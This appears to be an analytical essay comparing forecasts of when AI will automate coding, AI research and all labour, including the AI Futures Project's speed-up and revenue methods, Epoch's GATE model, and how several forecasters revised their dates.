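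In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the compute that an automated coder needs. Its forecasters prefer the one based on coding speed-up, which they also explain with a version that uses three numbers.

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles the speed of coding at leading companies, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

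| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 2029.2 | 2030.3 | 2034.0 |
| 1.5x | 2028.1 | 2028.8 | 2031.0 |
| 2x | 2027.8 | 2028.4 | 2030.1 |
| 4x | 2027.4 | 2027.7 | 2028.8 |

*Year in which the speed-up reaches 20. Arithmetic from the three-number model.*

If the true speed-up is 1.5 instead of 2, the date is five months later, which is one doubling time. Getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two moves the date by 21 months. The present speed-up matters a lot only if it is very low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

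The evidence for the doubling time is weak for such an important number. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who put the speed-up at 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and at 4 with one released in April 2026. These figures imply a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually far above the company's capability trend, and Kokotajlo raises it to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

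If employees exaggerated by the same proportion both times, the doubling time would still be right. But the earlier figure is the median for a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Two such figures are weak evidence for a trend that has to hold for another four doublings.

This method uses the same curve as METR's model. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up minus one equals f/(1−f), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. When that ratio grows exponentially, the automated share f follows a logistic curve. At METR's initial growth rates, the ratio doubles about every nine months for a middle value of 1/v, and every five to fourteen months across the range. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of METR's plausible range, which explains much of the difference between their dates.

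The comparison isn't exact, since Kokotajlo's figure is for coding and METR's is for all AI research. Their thresholds also differ. Automating 95 percent of the work corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, and automating 99 percent corresponds to a 100-fold speed-up. At Kokotajlo's pace, going from 95 to 99 percent would take another year.

The full AI Futures Model uses a logistic curve that levels off above 100 percent (105 by default), whereas METR's levels off at exactly 100. The higher ceiling lets AI take over the last coding task at a finite level of capability. The forecasters set today's speed-up and its growth rate, and the model calculates from them how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In this version, the estimate for today therefore helps to place the endpoint.

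### Anchoring by revenue

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project fits a curve to this relationship, guesses the leading company's revenue when it first has an automated coder, and converts that revenue into a score on the index and then into a date.

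The forecasters' middle estimates are that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, an automated coder is about 15 months away if it arrives when revenue is ten times today's, and two and a half years away if it arrives at a hundred times. Revenue is much easier to measure than coding speed-up, but nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to an automated coder. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much of its compute a company spends on serving customers.

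Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the results in those proportions. The forecasters give coding speed-up the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how large a speed-up an automated coder implies and expect a steadier trend. Time horizons are easier to measure than speed-ups and more informative about coding than revenue is.

The three methods give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the threshold for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. One of them had seen the simple speed-up model's results before setting his own values for it.

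### Epoch's GATE model

In Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), full automation covers all labour in the economy. This is broader than Davidson's definition, which covers cognitive work, because the model assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, including tasks that would really need a robot.

The automation curve depends on a starting share, the effective compute required for full automation, and a gap below that requirement. The automated share stays at its starting value until effective compute enters the gap. Each further order of magnitude then adds the same number of percentage points until the share reaches 100 percent.

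Suppose full automation requires 1e32 effective FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and the starting share is 5 percent. The share stays at 5 percent up to 1e28, then reaches 29 percent at 1e29 and 52.5 percent at 1e30. Raising the starting share to 10 percent lifts the lower part of the curve, to 32.5 percent at 1e29 for example, but full automation still requires 1e32.

Epoch AI sets the starting share at the value that makes the model's spending on compute match actual spending as a share of world output, rather than estimating it from tasks. The default figures are $200 billion of spending and $110 trillion of output, a share of about 0.2 percent. Like Davidson's inference from AI revenue, this method measures purchases rather than capability.

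*GATE* suggests starting the gap at the point where AI can do 10 or 20 percent of tasks. The effect of reaching 20 percent early then again depends on whether the user holds the gap or the requirement fixed. In the model, the largest training run at the start of 2025 uses 5e25 effective FLOP. If that was enough to automate 20 percent of tasks, a gap of four orders of magnitude would put the requirement at 5e29 FLOP, measured with 2025 algorithms.

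Reaching 20 percent automation early also affects investment less in GATE than in Davidson's model, where spending rises rapidly once AI can do 6 percent of tasks. GATE's planner knows the future and invests before automation pays off. Epoch AI reports in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that with default settings this planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. In an optional setting, investors learn from the automation they observe, so a high share automated today could start the investment boom earlier.

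Extra run-time compute has a large effect on the date of full automation. By default, developers can replace one OOM of training compute with two OOMs of run-time compute, up to a limit of five OOMs of run-time compute. AI can therefore do tasks that would otherwise need a training run 2.5 OOMs, or about 300 times, larger than the largest so far. This brings the date forward by 2.3 years if training runs grow by 1.08 OOMs a year, or by five years if they grow by 0.5.

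The saving may not be achievable in practice, because running such an AI takes so much compute. The default requirement for one digital worker on the hardest tasks is 1e24 FLOP a year. The world had about 1e28 available for running AI at the start of 2025, enough for 10,000 workers. If developers make up for the full 2.5 OOMs of missing training, each worker needs 100,000 times as much compute, and the same chips can't support even one. For the hardest work, AI could be able to perform a task years before it can readily automate it.

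In its announcement of GATE, Epoch AI says that even under cautious assumptions about research, the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters give artificial general intelligence in 2034. Epoch AI stresses that the model's outputs follow from the assumptions a user enters and are not Epoch AI's forecasts.

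### Dates for different endpoints

| Model | Reading of the present | Endpoint | Date | What moves the date most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 25–50% of AI research automatable in January 2026 | 99% of AI research | 2032 | Compute needed to raise the share |
| AI Futures Project, time horizon | Length of coding tasks AI can do | All coding at an AI company | 2029 or 2034 | Whether doublings get easier |
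| AI Futures Project, coding speed-up | 2x in August 2026 | All coding at an AI company | 2028 | How fast the speed-up grows |
| GATE | Compute spending as a share of output | All labour | 2034 | Requirement for full automation, and investment |

*The AI Futures Project rows use Kokotajlo's estimates. The 2028 date is arithmetic from the three-number model. The last column for GATE is a judgement from its equations and default results.*

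A date of 2028 for automating coding is consistent with one of 2034 for all labour. The December version of the AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's parameters, gives a 43 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) within three years. Lifland raises this to 60 percent to allow for AI that also speeds up chip research and the wider economy. AI that only matches people at all cognitive work would come sooner than superintelligence, but on either figure there is a substantial chance that it arrives years after human programmers are no longer needed.

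## Forecasters who moved their dates because of present use

Forecasters also change their dates without rerunning a model. They move full automation closer because AI revenue is higher than they expected, or further away because AI still can't edit a transcript properly. Few say what share of work they think AI can do, so readers have to work out what has changed in their reasoning.

### The 2023 dialogue

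In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate on the forum LessWrong, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, gave 40. This milestone is narrower than Davidson's full automation because it leaves out in-person jobs such as plumbing.

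Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their forecasts on compute. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's model, as extended by Davidson and Epoch, was the best available, but his estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers. He gave less weight to comparisons with the brain. He also expected developers to get by with training mostly on very short tasks and a small number of long ones.

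When Davidson published his model, Kokotajlo suggested running it with a requirement of 3e29 effective FLOP for full automation instead of 1e36. He also proposed two optional changes, which were to narrow the gap between 20 percent and full automation from four orders of magnitude to two and to double the return to software research. With the lower requirement and the narrower gap, 20 percent automation takes 3e27 effective FLOP, measured in 2022 terms as in the public model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of about 1.1e26 physical FLOP at the start of 2025 reaches that level.

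Kokotajlo's settings therefore imply a 20 percent point of almost exactly the size and date that people now propose. He derived it from his chosen requirement and gap, not from a judgment of how much work any existing system could do. The match depends on his narrower gap, because with four OOMs the 20 percent point would have been 3e25, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run, and AI could already have automated a fifth of cognitive work in 2023.

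Cotra gave a 25 percent chance that AI would reach the remote-work milestone within three or four years, while developers could still enlarge training runs by spending more on existing chips. After that, she expected developers to need new factories and data centres, which would slow them down. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not reach the milestone before the slowdown.

Erdil gave compute models about half the weight. He saw a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to full automation and expected it to take much longer. Overall, he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

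Suppose the compute view, which makes up half of Erdil's forecast, gives an 80 percent chance of full automation within 40 years. For his overall median to be 40 years, the other half must give a 20 percent chance. Placing 20 percent automation early would bring forward the dates in the compute half but not the other half, unless it also persuaded him to trust compute models more.

The forecasters already disagreed about what limited use meant. Cotra was surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models, since the products of 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021. This made her more willing to believe GPT-4 was four orders of magnitude of training compute away from an AI that could replace a remote OpenAI engineer and think ten times as fast. Kokotajlo thought the shortage only showed that fixing faults and finding customers takes time. He argued that even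 if AI progress stopped, people building on existing models could raise AI's economic value by up to two orders of magnitude by 2030. Cotra replied that it is easier to grow from $1 billion a year to $100 billion than from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

Kokotajlo described those four OOMs as ten years of progress, or 0.4 OOMs a year. If they are OOMs of effective compute, developers would achieve them in under four years at the faster rate of 1.08 OOMs a year. Cotra's interpretation of the weak products would then have added much less time to her forecast than she or Kokotajlo supposed.

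Kokotajlo also wrote a short scenario that ended with superintelligent AI in late 2026. For each stage, the three forecasters said how likely they would consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if the scenario had come true up to that point.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Many people use AI agents as assistants | 65% | 37% | 12% |
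| A larger model plays some new games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers report doubled productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

*Probability of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to that stage. The table leaves out the first stage, a new model with no agent training, and the last, AGI itself.*

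By the time millions of people treat AI as a coworker, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) would have risen ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. The three broadly agreed on how strong this evidence would be, and differed mainly in how likely they had thought AGI was beforehand. Kokotajlo has since judged that the world reached about this stage a few months later than in his scenario.

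### Revenue and Erdil's dates

When several people reviewed the dialogue around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and would earn around $30 billion in 2026 if its revenue kept tripling. Erdil had expected individual AI companies to reach that level in about ten years.

In a comment on *AI Timelines*, Erdil agreed that revenue was an important surprise and shortened his estimate of the time until all remote-capable jobs are automated from 40 years to 30. Because more than a year had passed since his earlier estimate, the date moved from about 2063 to about 2055. Revenue was growing about three times as fast as he had expected, but he shortened the remaining time by only a quarter because he thought full automation depended on AI's ability to act on its own and stay coherent over long tasks,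 which had improved no faster than he expected.

Erdil (2025) soon moved his date again. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. He extrapolated revenue until it matched the pay of the workers AI would replace, and still didn't date 20 percent automation. Remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, from which he estimated about $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

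Erdil expected growth to slow because it had slowed in earlier booms. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. He thought it most plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30 percent with each doubling. If seven doublings remain and the first takes a year, all seven would take seven years without a slowdown and 26 years with the one he expected. If the growth rate fell by only 20 percent per doubling, they would take 15 years. Most of the difference between a date in the early 2030s and one in the 2040s therefore comes from the assumed slowdown, and hardly any from what AI could do in 2025.

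The date also depends on which companies' revenue is extrapolated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion around the end of 2030.

Revenue then grew even faster. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that in the six months to mid-2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a pace of eightfold a year, while the world's AI compute tripled yearly. This counts against one of Erdil's premises. He had found that revenue per chip had stayed roughly flat since ChatGPT, at about $10,000 a year per H100, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI automated the whole economy. If the two companies' share of the world's chips stayed constant, their revenue per chip was growing about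 2.7-fold a year.

However, six months of growth is a poor basis for a long forecast. For example, Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue alone would equal world output in early 2028.

Erdil's second reason for his date concerns the chips needed to run AI rather than to train it. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, and took the computing power of all human brains as a natural threshold. At his estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for each brain, the total is about 8e24 FLOP per second. Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied about 4e21 at the end of 2024. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach the threshold in late 2031, but Erdil assumed slower growth, with capacity reaching the threshold only after spending had risen to $10 trillion a year. On this argument, even if AI could perform all remote work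 in 2030, there might not be enough chips to automate it readily.

### The missing assistants

Cotra also brought her dates forward, mainly because of benchmark results. She had funded benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years. By the start of 2025, it looked as though AI would need only one to one and a half years. She added that these gains seemed to reach real-world use with only a moderate lag, but said the evidence for this was noisier.

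Greenblatt put his estimate at the geometric mean of Kokotajlo's four years and Cotra's original 13, or about seven years. Cotra said her timelines were now similar to Greenblatt's, perhaps slightly longer, which means she had cut her estimate nearly in half.

Some of what Cotra saw of AI in use counted toward a later date. She had expected agents that could book flights and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but they hadn't, and she still got almost no use out of AI herself. She said that if she had seen these assistants as well as the faster test results, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. She reasoned that if their arrival in 2024 would have been evidence for an early date, their absence had to be at least some evidence for a later one.

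Kokotajlo still had a median of 2027 and saw little reason to change it. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, useful assistants arrive only in early 2026, a year or two before superintelligence. He had therefore predicted their absence in 2024, so it was hardly evidence against his forecast. He also took the heavy use of AI by programmers at the leading companies as a sign that the automation of AI research was roughly on schedule.

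Low use is weak evidence against a forecast like Kokotajlo's, in which use can stay low until shortly before full automation. But he did predict useful assistants by about 2026, and in programming they arrived by then. According to Wiblin, programmers began leaving whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

Kokotajlo's dates have still moved in both directions. By June 2025 his median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028. During the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reports, his median for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

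Cotra also heard from many sceptics, including people at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By her account, they argued that AI is too unreliable and risky for people to use widely, so large effects on the world are much further away than short forecasts imply. This argument is about deployment, so it doesn't change the date of full automation in Davidson's sense unless unreliability also means that AI can't do the work. Cotra took the argument more seriously than she used to because it matched her own experience.

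In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her December 2024 predictions for 2025 and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. A forecaster who had moved the date of full automation later because AI earned too little should then have moved it earlier again.

### Patel's longer dates

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, lengthened his timelines because of his own attempts to use AI, though he doesn't say what they had been. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short language tasks. He argues that the main problem is that the models can't learn on the job. An editor gradually works out what he and his audience like, whereas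 a model loses what it has picked up when the session ends.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. This figure is an upper limit on lost jobs, and Patel expected AI to automate many tasks in jobs that people would keep, so the figure isn't a 20 percent point on Davidson's measure, which he never used.

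His forecast also depended on compute. He expected the rapid growth of training runs to end by about 2030, after which progress would have to come mostly from algorithms and the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply. If the missing ability hadn't arrived by then, he thought the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Kokotajlo replied that they disagreed mainly about learning on the job, which he expected AI to manage by the end of 2028 because AI programmers would speed up the research. Greenblatt, whose median for drastic change was also about 2032, doubted that a lack of such learning was usually what held AI back. He thought that in software, agents still failed on tasks of a few hours because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. He also saw slow learning as a matter of degree. In his view, AI needed more examples than people do and was worse at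 judging its own work, but both weaknesses were shrinking.

By the end of the year Patel had shifted his argument from use to revenue. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) dismisses slow adoption as an excuse for missing capabilities. Patel argued that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI that worked like a person would be easier to hire, because it could read a firm's files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one the firm had already tried. He said businesses would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers, and put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that potential. With revenue of about $20 billion and knowledge workers' pay in the tens of trillions, the gap is closer to three orders of magnitude, which is still very large.

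Patel now expected AGI, which he defined as being able to automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, in the next decade or two. This milestone differs from the one he gave in June, so comparing the two dates doesn't show how far his view had moved. He admitted that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Anyone who dates 20 percent automation by how impressive a system seems could make the same mistake.

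Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was similarly pessimistic that autumn. Willison (2025) reports his view that it would take a decade to get working agents, meaning something like an employee or intern one would hire. Two months later, new coding tools made him feel that his profession was being transformed. That doesn't commit him to an earlier date for employee-like agents, because a programmer can get a great deal from an agent that still needs supervision.

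### Why the same low use supports different dates

Suppose AI currently replaces 1 percent of cognitive work. One forecaster thinks firms quickly buy any labour that is good enough, and concludes that AI can do little more than 1 percent. Another thinks firms are slow to buy it, and that AI could already do 20 percent. On Davidson's curve, their estimates are two orders of magnitude apart.

| What low use means | OOMs to full automation | Date at 0.5 OOMs a year | Date at 1.08 OOMs a year |
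|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do only 1 percent of the work | 6 | 2038 | 2031.6 |
| AI can do 20 percent, and deployment lags | 4 | 2034 | 2029.7 |

*Arithmetic, counting from the start of 2026, with no help from AI.*

A forecaster who already expected adoption to lag behind capability has no reason to move the date when use stays low for another year. One who expected quick adoption has to lower their estimate of what AI can do, but on Davidson's curve this makes their date for full automation only two to four years later. That is too small a change to explain why one person expects full automation around 2028 and another around 2045.

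Those forecasters must also disagree about the gap or the growth rate. Erdil expects growth to slow. Patel takes low use as a sign that AI lacks an ability that today's training methods don't provide. If he is right, the remaining distance may not be a fixed number of orders of magnitude, and full automation can't happen until researchers find a way for AI to learn on the job.

Patel's argument about hiring is much more persuasive about full automation than about the 20 percent point. If AI could do everything a remote employee does, firms would be unlikely to leave trillions of dollars unclaimed for long. But if AI can do only a fifth of the tasks, firms have to reorganise jobs before they gain much from it. Low revenue is therefore strong evidence that AI can't yet replace whole workers, but much weaker evidence that it can't do 20 percent of their tasks.

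Both sides also risk reading too much into the present. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* discusses a 2013 prediction by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who thought computers would take over work only where programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Generative AI, which learns from examples instead, proved them wrong. Even an accurate list of what AI can't do today may be a poor guide to which tasks will remain difficult.

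### Greenblatt's update from task performance

Greenblatt moved his dates in early 2026 because of what AI could do when he used it himself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a little under 30 percent. His argument did not rely on general adoption or revenue.

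He had given AI agents two very large software projects, with an hour or two of initial guidance and occasional reminders. He judged that they did three to twelve months of useful work on each. The projects suited AI because it could write its own tests and keep revising until the software passed, so a bad decision seldom ruined the result. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimated that AI succeeded half the time at work that would take a person between a month and several years.

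AI did much worse on a difficult AI research problem, although its results were also easy to check. It made between a few days and slightly over a week of progress, because it chose poor ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. Much AI research needs that judgement or expensive experiments, so he expects success at easily checked software to speed it up only moderately at first.

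He now thinks AI is further along than he had believed, and he expects faster progress in 2026 because developers will use much more training compute and AI will help more with the research. He doesn't say what share of all cognitive work AI can do, and his evidence couldn't establish that share because it comes from the kind of work that suits AI best.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that test results also surprised Cotra, as METR's measurements made her January forecasts for software look much too conservative within weeks. Her median date for AI research "parity", when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, is early 2030. Greenblatt's median is early 2031, according to Redwood Research.

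Greenblatt also points out that adding median times to median dates can mislead. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all remote work are about three and a half years apart. But if parity comes before 2035, his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances accumulate, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the medians for each step. A forecaster who takes an uncertain median date for 20 percent automation and adds the median time from there to full automation will therefore tend to put full automation too early. This error doesn't arise if the date of 20 percent automation is already known.
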